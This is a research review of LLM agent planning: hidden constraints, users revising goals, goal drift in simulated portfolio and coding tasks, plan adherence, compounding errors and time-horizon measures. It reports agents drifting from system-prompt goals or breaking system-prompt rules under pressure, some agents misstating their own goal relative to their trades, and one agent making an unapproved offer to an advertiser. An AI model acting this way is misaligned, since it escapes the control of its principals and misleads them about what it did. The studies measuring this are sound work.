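| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.75% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 61.9% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% | 0.24 | 0.61 |

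Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraints more often than any other model, but more than half of its runs ended with a plan that broke no constraint but wasn't good enough. The size of its gap to GPT-5 may depend on the pass mark. Gemini's plans averaged 4.06 for task completion, barely above the mark, while GPT-5's averaged 4.57, so a slightly lower mark could have raised Gemini's pass rate a lot.

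The ten models averaged 0.295 repeated violations of world constraints and 0.503 of user constraints per task. About 18% of runs ended early because the agent kept breaking constraints it already knew about. The same share of runs never produced a plan satisfying every constraint, so all of these runs ended because of repeated violations rather than the turn limit.

Models did worse as constraints accumulated. Both measures of success fell from the easiest level to the hardest, which has about 80 constraints per task. The judges' ratings also tended to fall from turn to turn within a run. The decline across turns is weaker evidence, because runs on easy tasks finish early, so the later turns come mostly from hard tasks.

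Forgetting explains only part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues added a list of all the revealed constraints to every prompt, the share of runs that satisfied them typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But the list rarely helped models find a method that worked, and the share of correct plans rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested.

When models received feedback on the quality of their plans and had up to six extra turns to fix low ratings, the share of correct plans rose by about 10 points. But the share that satisfied the constraints fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 points for two open ones. The models seem to have addressed the latest feedback at the expense of earlier requirements.

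User constraints alone were harder than world constraints alone, perhaps because each one rules out more options. A missing iron removes one tool, while a user's dislike of high heat rules out the iron, a steamer and a hair dryer. An agent also can't discover such a preference by looking around the house. In AdaPlanBench, it learns of the preference by proposing a plan that violates it, which does no harm because the plans are only text, but an agent that acted before learning of it could ruin the suit.

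### Users who change their minds

An agent can carry on if the user only rewords a goal. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied changes that affect the result. They took 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum, and had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each request in three ways. In an addition, the first request leaves out a detail that the user supplies later. In a revision, it contains a mistake that the user corrects. In a retraction, it contains an extra condition that the user withdraws.

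The update always restores the original task, so the original answer still works for grading. The researchers first let an agent carry out the faulty request to the end, then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the user's update and let the agent continue. The table shows success rates for four of the six models, calculated from the published counts. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the update.

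| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All the models used the updates, and most of the successful runs finished within about ten actions of the message. The harm done by the interruption itself is less clear, because Zou and colleagues did not report how often each model succeeds when given the full request at the start. The failures at 55% may mostly reflect hard tasks. The bracketed figures for retractions also look too high. Each update was supposed to be essential, yet Opus reached the right result 30% of the time without one, so many of the withdrawn conditions can't have mattered much.

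One failed run shows how an agent can accept an update without fully acting on it. The user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent has already requested a route from downtown Pittsburgh when the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum. The agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old address in the "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong trip. A successful agent changes the address and has the site recalculate the route before answering.

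In another experiment, the first request had three faults and the user corrected them one at a time. Opus's success rate rose from 5.5% with no corrections to 21.2% after one, 36.4% after two and 41.8% after three. With all three corrections, the tasks are the same as in the table, where Opus scored 52% to 55% after a single update. Several corrections therefore seem harder to handle than one. DeepSeek V3.1 did not improve with the third correction, scoring 21.2% after two and 20.6% after three.

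### What to keep after a change

The updates in these tests were meant to leave earlier progress intact. But a change often makes some of the work useless, and the agent has to decide which parts. Starting again is safe but discards useful work, while keeping everything can produce an answer to the old question.

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes sorting each finished step into one of three groups: keep, patch (repair with little work) or discard. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews too, all three results remain valid. If the user no longer needs a high rating, the agent drops the last filter and widens the list it was about to rank. If the user wants to be near the airport, the location filter is out of date, and so is everything after it.

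In the airport case, the rating filter is the easy step to get wrong. The user still wants the same rating, so the step looks valid, but it filtered a list of hotels in the wrong place. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can always decide correctly whether to keep a step's result by looking only at the step's own condition. The proof compares two situations in which the rating filter looks identical. In the first, the list it received is still good, so discarding the result wastes work, while in the second the list is out of date, so keeping the result is a mistake. Any such rule gives the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

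The remedy is to record which conditions each step depends on. The language model then only classifies the type of change the user has made. A program keeps a step only if the change affects none of that step's conditions and every step that feeds into it has also been kept.

Chowdhury tested this on 1,080 changes to travel tasks from CostBench. Perfect decisions cut the average cost from 119.15 for a restart to 67.95, a saving of 43%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, achieved 44% of that saving when it judged the steps one at a time. When it only had to classify the change, it achieved all of the saving with standard wording and 90% with more natural wording. In a second test, on artificial tasks with more complicated dependencies, step-by-step judgement achieved 28% of the possible saving and reused 30 out-of-date results, while a single classification achieved all of it and reused none. GPT-4o-mini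 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also made perfect decisions in that test when they classified the change once.

These results are convincing evidence for how to divide the work, but the program had a complete record of the dependencies because Chowdhury's software generated it. An agent on an ordinary website would have to create the record itself, and it could keep a bad result if it missed a dependency. The safe response is to treat an undocumented step as depending on everything, which means redoing more work.

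Keeping old messages can lower an agent's pass rate even when its earlier work is sound. In Chowdhury's 120 runs with GPT-5, agents that kept both their partial results and the full message history passed 11% of the time, no better than agents that restarted. When agents kept the results but had the history replaced with a summary of what was done and what remained, the pass rate rose to 52%.

### A booking that is half complete

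A booking is a harder test of the method, because some of its steps have effects outside the agent's records. Suppose the agent has bought a flight to Lisbon and reserved a hotel in the centre when the user asks to stay near the airport instead:

| Finished step | Depends on | Decision | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable flight | City, dates | Keep | Nothing |
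| List hotels in the centre | City, dates, location | Discard | Search near the airport |
| Remove hotels below four stars | The list, rating | Discard | Filter the new list |
| Reserve a hotel with a €50 deposit | The filtered list | Discard | Cancel the reservation |

The method gives sensible results for the flight, the list and the filter. For the reservation, "discard" is misleading, since deleting the agent's record of a reservation doesn't cancel it. An agent that planned the hotel search again without cancelling the first booking would leave the user with two rooms. Chowdhury excludes tools with effects like this, and also changes that arrive while a tool call, such as a payment, is still running.

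The ordinary planning definitions can fill the gap. The reservation is a fact in the current state s′, and cancelling it is an action with a precondition (the deadline hasn't passed) and a cost (the deposit). The new goal has to include holding no room in the centre, because otherwise a plan could satisfy it without cancelling. The agent should reserve the new room before cancelling the old one, in case the airport hotels are full.

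The user should decide whether the move is worth losing €50, since they may not have thought about the deposit when they asked for the change. Searching for a new room is free, so the agent should do that first and then ask the user before committing to anything. If the user had changed the dates instead, the flight would have become useless too, and no later action could recover its price.

### When the goal becomes impossible

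Sometimes a change in the environment makes the original goal unachievable, even though nobody wants a different one. In *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, Cox and Veloso (1998) argued that a planner in a changing world often has to modify its goals as well as its plans. They classified these goal changes, which they called goal transformations, and built a planner that could choose one automatically, particularly when resources changed.

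*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) gives the example of a truck that has to deliver two packages but uses more fuel than expected. One option is to deliver only one package, which weakens the goal by keeping only part of it. Another is to unload both packages at a location between their destinations, which replaces the goal because neither package reaches its destination.

A goal can also be weakened without dropping any object from it. Suppose a robot has to build a tower of four blocks with mortar in all three joints, but has only one piece of mortar left. If the planner requires three cemented joints, it finds no plan and the robot builds nothing. If two of the conditions change from "cemented to" to "on", the robot can build the whole tower with one cemented joint.

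Several substitutes may be possible, so the agent needs a way to choose. A 2023 method by Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso compares substitutes by how far the new goal is from the old one, how well it fits the actions already taken and how much its plan would cost. An agent can estimate the cost and the fit fairly objectively. Distance is harder to estimate because it depends on what the goal was for. If one package contains medicine and the other contains books, delivering the medicine is clearly better than leaving both halfway, but an agent that knows only the addresses can't tell.

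The user can settle such questions in advance or teach the agent over time. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes a system for simulated search and rescue. When a goal is impossible, the system can drop it or defer it until conditions change. If a human trainer suggests a different goal, the system updates its rules to make the same choice in similar situations.

### Asking, adapting or reporting

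Asking the user makes sense when they have information the agent can't find elsewhere and a wrong guess would cause a large loss. If a guess has probability *q* of being wrong, a wrong guess causes a loss *L*, and answering a question burdens the user by an amount *a*, asking is worthwhile when *qL* > *a*. With a 20% chance of losing a €50 deposit, the expected loss is €10, which probably outweighs the trouble of answering a short question.

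The rise from 5.5% to 41.8% in Zou and colleagues' tests shows how valuable the user's information can be. But the simulated users volunteered it, so the figures don't show whether the agents would have known what to ask. The robot-planning system TAPAS failed when an agent assumed a battery level instead of asking the user, who could have supplied it.

An agent can adapt without asking the user when the goal is unchanged, the new plan stays within the user's limits and mistakes are easy to undo. In the nine-room building described earlier, guessing from reliable statistics saved model calls, and wrong guesses did no harm. Asking before every guess would have removed that benefit.

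A model should report failure when no permitted plan can reach the goal. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* defines "blind commitment" as dropping a goal only once the agent believes it has achieved it. Such an agent would never report that a task is impossible. Current models aren't that rigid, but even the leading ones missed many of STT-Arena's impossible tasks. o1-preview also made the opposite mistake, declaring some solvable Blocksworld problems impossible.

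A useful report therefore gives the reason. A user who is told "Every four-star hotel in the centre is full on those dates" can check this and respond, perhaps by changing the dates, whereas "No suitable hotel found" could equally mean that the agent gave up too soon.

### Goal drift

The fourth case is the most worrying, because the user may not know that anything has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares forced a choice between the two. The agent then received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

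The main drift score is the share of the budget that the agent puts into the right stocks without this pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. A score of 0 means no drift. An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

All four models, all from 2024, drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to minimise emissions. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal, greatly reduced the drift.

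Agents had more trouble returning to a goal after setting it aside. In another experiment, the system prompt told them to make money first and then switch to cutting emissions, which included selling the polluting shares they had bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters in the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest setting it failed to sell a few of the old ones. In general, agents drifted more by keeping the wrong shares than by buying them.

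Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for the drift. They first tested whether the original instruction had become too distant by replacing the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most drift scores fell sharply. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. It would also fit GPT-5's improvement in Chowdhury's tests when a summary replaced its old messages.

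Arike and colleagues warned that their test was too easy to be useful for comparing future models, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) largely confirmed this. Under the same kind of pressure and with a firm prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted, but newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no or almost no drift over 30 quarters.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them GPT-4o mini's record of 30 quarters and let them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning tended to continue the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. After a longer record that included a planned switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old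 shares.

Loss of purpose explains only part of this, since GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt stated explicitly that the whole budget, including shares it already held, had to serve the goal. In a simulated emergency department, most models recovered well from the same kind of record, perhaps because sorting a queue of patients is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Drift also occurs outside investment games. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke rules in their system prompts when repeated pressure appealed to a safety-related value such as security. GPT-5 mini drifted most towards such values. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rules strictly when not pressured but was still vulnerable to pressure.

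### What makes a change of goal legitimate

The same action can be drift or a proper revision, depending on who authorised the change and whether the agent disclosed it. Moving a client's money into low-emission shares is good service if the client asked for it, but drift if the fund manager is reacting to a critical news story, however well the shares perform.

Only someone entitled to set a goal can authorize a change to it, and models differ in whose instructions they follow. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. The researchers count following the user as a failure, which is fair if the developer has reserved the choice of goal, but it is correct behavior if the developer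 lets users choose. Stating in the prompt who may change what would remove the ambiguity.

An agent can also fail by ignoring an authorised change. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The version of Claude that reasoned at length usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The models received no separate message about the change, so some may have missed it.

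Disclosure doesn't make an unauthorised change legitimate, but it gives the user a chance to reverse it. It also helps the user tell an objection from drift. In the emergency-department test, the assigned goal was to see insured patients before uninsured ones, and the model faced pressure to treat the sickest first. A model might have good reason to refuse the assigned goal, but the reader can't tell from the drift score whether it refused or lapsed. An agent that objects should state its objection instead of quietly reordering the queue.

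Asking an agent what its goal is helps detect drift but is not sufficient. Arike and colleagues asked agents this at the end of their runs, and the answers matched the drift scores well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong one. In the later tests, however, several models identified the right goal while holding the wrong shares. To catch that, the user needs a record of what the agent bought, sold and left alone.

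## Carrying out a plan over a long task

An agent can keep the right goal, write a good plan for it and still fail to finish. Suppose an agent attempts the three-block problem, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. It ends with A on B, but B and C are both on the table. Any of three faults could have led there:

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor plan | The plan never included putting B on C |
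| Good plan, not followed | The agent had the correct six-action plan but skipped the two actions that put B on C |
| Plan followed, step executed badly | The agent attempted all six actions, but the gripper missed C and set B down on the table |

All three failures end in the same state, so a success rate does not distinguish them, but they need different remedies. A validator would catch the poor plan, software that controls the order of steps would prevent the agent from skipping steps, and only a better gripper or a check after each action would help with the missed block. A success can also hide a fault, since an agent may ignore a bad plan and still reach the goal.

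To separate the causes of failure, researchers have to compare the plan with the actions, or hold one part of the system fixed while they vary another. Changes in the environment can also make a plan fail, but most of the experiments below don't include them.

### Declared plans and actual steps

In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared what agents planned with what they did. They tested three open-weight models on household tasks in ALFWorld, software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. For each task, the model first chose one of four planning modes:

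| Mode | How the agent works |
|---|---|
| Predefined | It writes a full plan and follows it without revising it |
| Sequential | It carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary |
| Hierarchical | It splits the task into subgoals and hands them to worker agents |
| Search | It writes several plans, carries out each one, and a judge picks the best run |

The model then wrote a plan, which the researchers added to the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. Nothing forced the agent to follow it. Afterwards, a program tried to match each step of the plan to the agent's actions. A run kept its plan if every step that the program could score appeared in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that did:

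| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract's range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The WebArena figures are also inconsistent. The main text gives 66% to 69% for plans averaging under four steps, but the results table gives 42% to 68% for plans averaging five to seven steps.

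Agents kept to long plans less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept to 91.7% of its plans with three steps or fewer, 49.6% of those with four or five, 4.8% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected, because skipping one step breaks a plan and longer plans have more steps to skip. DeepSeek kept to 36.7% of its plans with four or five steps, about what it would achieve by following each step 80% of the time. At that rate it would keep to about 23% of plans with six or seven steps, close to the 21.4% that Oota and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Gemma predicts 36% for plans with six or seven steps, far above the measured 4.8%, so Gemma seems to have followed individual steps less reliably when the plan was longer.

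Whether an agent followed its plan can be hard to judge. When two people labelled 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large difference between short and long plans.

### Enforcing the plan in software

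Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each mode, so that software controlled the order of the work. In hierarchical mode, for example, the program handed out the subgoals one after another and the model could not skip ahead. These are DeepSeek's success rates:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Model's chosen mode, enforced | Best mode for the benchmark, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
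| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |

In the headline result, enforcement raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Those figures are for the best mode, which the researchers identified by running every mode on every task. When DeepSeek chose the mode itself, enforcement raised success to 72.1% and 41.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, agents did slightly worse with a plan in the prompt than with no plan, so the gain over having no plan was only about 3 percentage points.

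Search carries out several plans and keeps the best run, which also gives it an advantage unrelated to following a plan. To control for this, Oota and colleagues gave the plain ReAct agent three attempts and the same judge. Search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, depending on the model. Hierarchical mode, which does not run competing plans, reached 84.0% on ALFWorld with DeepSeek, so the way the software organised the work mattered.

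The evidence is mixed on whether enforcement helps by making agents keep their plans. DeepSeek already kept most of its WebArena plans, and enforcing its chosen mode made no difference, which fits that explanation. But Gemma also kept most of its WebArena plans (61.4%) and still gained 13 points.

The models were poor at choosing a mode, and their choices worked no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. The quality of the written plan also predicted success poorly. A judge gave DeepSeek's plans the same average score, 2.84 out of 3, in two setups, but the success rate was 48% when the plans went into a ReAct agent's prompt and 64% when the sequential executor used them. Across individual ALFWorld tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success never exceeded 0.18. This may be partly because most plans scored close to the maximum, which left little variation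 to correlate with success. The judge, the small Gemma model, may also have missed important faults.

### When an agent should leave its plan

In hierarchical mode on ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed every step of its plan in 37.1% of runs but reached the goal in 84.0%. In at least 46.9% of runs, then, it reached the goal without completing every planned step.

An agent can have good reason to depart from its plan. A plan for finding a mug might be to look on the countertop, then in the cabinet, then in the drawer. If the mug is on the countertop, a sensible agent skips the other two steps, but a strict comparison with the plan would still count this as a departure. It would also count a departure when an agent replans by dropping a step that has become impossible.

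Letting the models revise their plans helped on some tasks and not on others. On ALFWorld, all three models did better in sequential mode than in predefined mode, by 4 to 11 points. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen and Gemma did better with the fixed plan, by 6 and 8 points, while DeepSeek did slightly worse. An agent in ALFWorld has to guess where objects are, so its first plan is often wrong. Most software repairs follow a familiar order of finding the fault, changing the code and running the tests. Revising the plan on these tasks may mostly have led agents to leave out steps, although Oota and colleagues did not test this.

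Departing from the plan is an error if the agent skips a step that is still needed. An agent that already holds the mug it needs can skip searching the cabinet. An agent that skips the tests after a software repair has made a mistake even if the repair is correct, because nobody has verified it. Steps that a user has approved need more care. If the user agreed to delete old files because the plan began with a backup, the agent shouldn't skip the backup without asking, however safe the deletion looks.

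### Subgoals and clicks on live websites

The March 2026 study *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tested planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 tasks on live websites. One task was to find the nearest branch of a games shop, look up its opening hours and save it as the user's home store. The agent first wrote a list of subgoals, then tried to achieve each one through actions such as clicking and typing. After each subgoal, a language model judged whether the agent had achieved it.

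The researchers used GPT-5-nano for most of the analysis, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison. These are all small, cheap models, and larger ones might fail for different reasons.

For the reference plans, experts had marked the essential points of each task. GPT-5-nano turned these into steps, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The reference plans had 3.04 steps on average, while GPT-5-nano's own plans had 5.51 in ordinary language and 4.39 in PDDL. The longer plans mostly covered the right ground in too much detail:

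| | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact counterpart | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into smaller ones | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps only partly covered | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The ordinary-language plans left out few steps, but almost a third of the steps they included had no counterpart in the reference plan. Each extra step is another place where an agent can go wrong. Carrying out the ordinary-language plans took 11.94 actions on average, compared with 7.08 for the reference plans.

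To test execution separately from planning, the researchers gave the models the reference plans. The models still had trouble finding the right element on a page and controlling it, and the researchers concluded that execution was the main bottleneck. Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled with execution the most.

An agent that repeatedly failed at a subgoal could replan once, either continuing from its last successful subgoal or writing a new plan from scratch. After replanning, exact matches with the human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL, but agents completed more subgoals and tasks. By then the model had seen how the website worked, and a plan that suits the site can be better than one that matches an expert's outline. A revised plan may also leave out steps the agent has already finished, which could explain why missing steps in the PDDL plans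 rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

GPT-5-nano compared the plans and judged all three models' results, including its own. The researchers checked only a subset of its judgements by hand, so small differences between the scores mean little.

### A different answer from stronger models

Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion with newer models. They used 600 simulated business tasks in areas such as sales, finance and customer support. Their agent divided each turn into three decisions:

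1. Planning: search for more tools, use one, or stop.
2. Selection: pick a tool from those found so far.
3. Execution: fill in the details the tool needs, such as a customer's name or a date.

Claude Opus 5.5 made all three decisions in the standard version. Cao and Liu then gave one decision at a time to the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5. Success fell by a relative 42% when Haiku handled planning, 21% when it handled selection and 30% when it handled execution. These figures are from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives somewhat different ones, but planning is the most sensitive part in both.

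Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "planning". In the web study, a plan is a list of subgoals written in advance, and everything the agent does to achieve a subgoal is execution. Cao and Liu use "planning" to mean choosing what to do next on every turn, so much of what they call planning would count as execution or replanning in the web study. The two results could both be true of agents that know roughly what a task involves but often choose a bad next step.

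The experiments also measure different things. Replacing Opus with Haiku shows which decision suffers most from a weaker model, but not which decision causes the most failures when Opus makes all three.

When Cao and Liu gave Opus a description of how tasks in each area usually go, along with the tools those tasks needed, its success rate rose from 33% to 55%. This made a larger difference than any of the substitutions. Some of that gain must have come from Opus not having to search for the right tools.

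Knowing exactly what the result should be helped much less in another test. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) had coding agents take over software projects after long conversations about the requirements. Six combinations of model and harness each attempted 37 changes, and they fully delivered 11 of the 222 attempts (4.95%). When Chen supplied a correct list of the requirements, they delivered only 18 (8.11%). Although 96% of the projects still built and 91% passed the old tests, only 9% passed the tests for the new change. Misunderstanding the user can't explain all of these failures. The list gave the agents the goal but no plan for reaching it, so the remaining failures could come from planning or from execution.

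### Errors that lead to more errors

On a long task, an agent works with a record of everything it has done so far, including its mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how those mistakes affect later steps. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only execution could go wrong. The models still failed when simple tasks became long enough.

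The length of the text was part of the problem, but models were also more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their own mistakes from earlier turns, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Suppose a model keeps a running count of stock over 100 deliveries and adds one of them wrongly. That error will carry into every later total. Self-conditioning means that the model also becomes more likely to make a new mistake when adding the next delivery, even though the sum is no harder. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text's existing patterns, and a text full of errors tends to contain more of them later on.

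The effect matters most on tasks where an agent could recover from one error. If the model has a 1% chance of error on each of 100 steps, it makes one error on average and has a 37% chance of making none. If the chance of error rises to 5% after the first error, the average rises to about 2.5. The chance of a perfect run stays at 37%, because the higher rate applies only to runs that already contain an error.

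Increasing model size alone did not eliminate self-conditioning, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. Reasoning also let models carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. Presumably a model that works out each step afresh relies less on the pattern of its earlier answers.

A long message history can still hurt models that reason. In Chowdhury's tests, GPT-5 did much better when a summary replaced its full message history. The old messages contained outdated work as well as any errors, so self-conditioning may not be the cause, but removing them is the remedy in either case. The million-move Towers of Hanoi system passed on only the current position and the previous move, which left no earlier mistakes to imitate.

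Sinha and colleagues also point out that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. If errors are independent and any error makes the task fail, a model with accuracy p per step has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

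### Whole projects and time horizons

Two results from late 2026 seem hard to reconcile. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report that public models now have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's figure for March 2025 was about one hour. Yet Chua (2026), in *HandsOffBench*, found that no system could complete a single everyday project from start to finish.

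HandsOffBench contains 32 projects collected from people with varied backgrounds. The agent works in a simulated world with 70 web applications, and a project can take thousands of steps. Later subtasks depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one.

| | METR's time horizons | HandsOffBench |
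|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Largely software tasks with checkable answers | Everyday projects across many applications |
| Measure of length | Time a skilled person needs | Steps the agent takes |
| What counts as success | Completing the task | Meeting all the criteria for a subtask or project |
| What the headline figure means | The task length at which the model succeeds half the time | The share of subtasks or projects fully completed |

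The type of task accounts for some of the gap. Companies can train models on software problems by running the code and rewarding what works, which is much harder to do when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update included some tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

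Dependence between subtasks makes projects harder still. Chua ran some of the HandsOffBench subtasks separately, with the same scoring, and agents did substantially better than when the subtasks were part of a project. The difference probably comes both from the length of the run, which is Chua's explanation, and from the agent having to use its own earlier work. For example, a wrong figure in a budget can spoil a later booking that the agent would otherwise have got right.

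Scores drop similarly in software projects. OpenHands' *EvoClaw* reports that coding agents often score above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best system scored 38.03% when it had to keep developing the same program, making each change work without breaking earlier ones. This comparison is less direct than Chua's because the scores on isolated tasks came from other benchmarks.

An agent's score depends on the scoring rule as much as on the tasks. HandsOffBench has an average of 195 criteria per project, and a project counts as complete only if the agent meets them all. An agent that met each criterion with an independent probability of 98% would complete about 2% of projects, or fewer than one of the 32. Real criteria tend to fail together, so the agent would complete more projects than this, but the example shows that an agent can meet most of the criteria and still score zero.

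The gap between partial and full credit also appears in SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company where requirements are spread among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Scores for individual subtasks, such as those in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), show how far an agent got before it failed.

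### What a 50% horizon means

A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent can work reliably for 27 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In a simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

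where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, P is one half.

The horizon is much shorter at a stricter success threshold. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. If the curve for the newest models has the same slope, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a user who wants to hand over a day's work without checking it.

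The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the rate of growth changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

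Work inside companies may be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models could complete with 80% success. The task lengths projected from METR's chart were 33 times the OpenAI estimate and 41 times the Google estimate. Naam derived those projections from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from that conversion.

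For an agent that works alone, consistency may matter more than average success rate. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office work in a simulated organisation. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of tasks in a single run. It attempted 94 tasks three times each, succeeding at least once on 84.0% of them but all three times on only 50.0%. Of the 32 tasks with mixed results, 16 had a failed run in which the agent did something it was not supposed to do, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.
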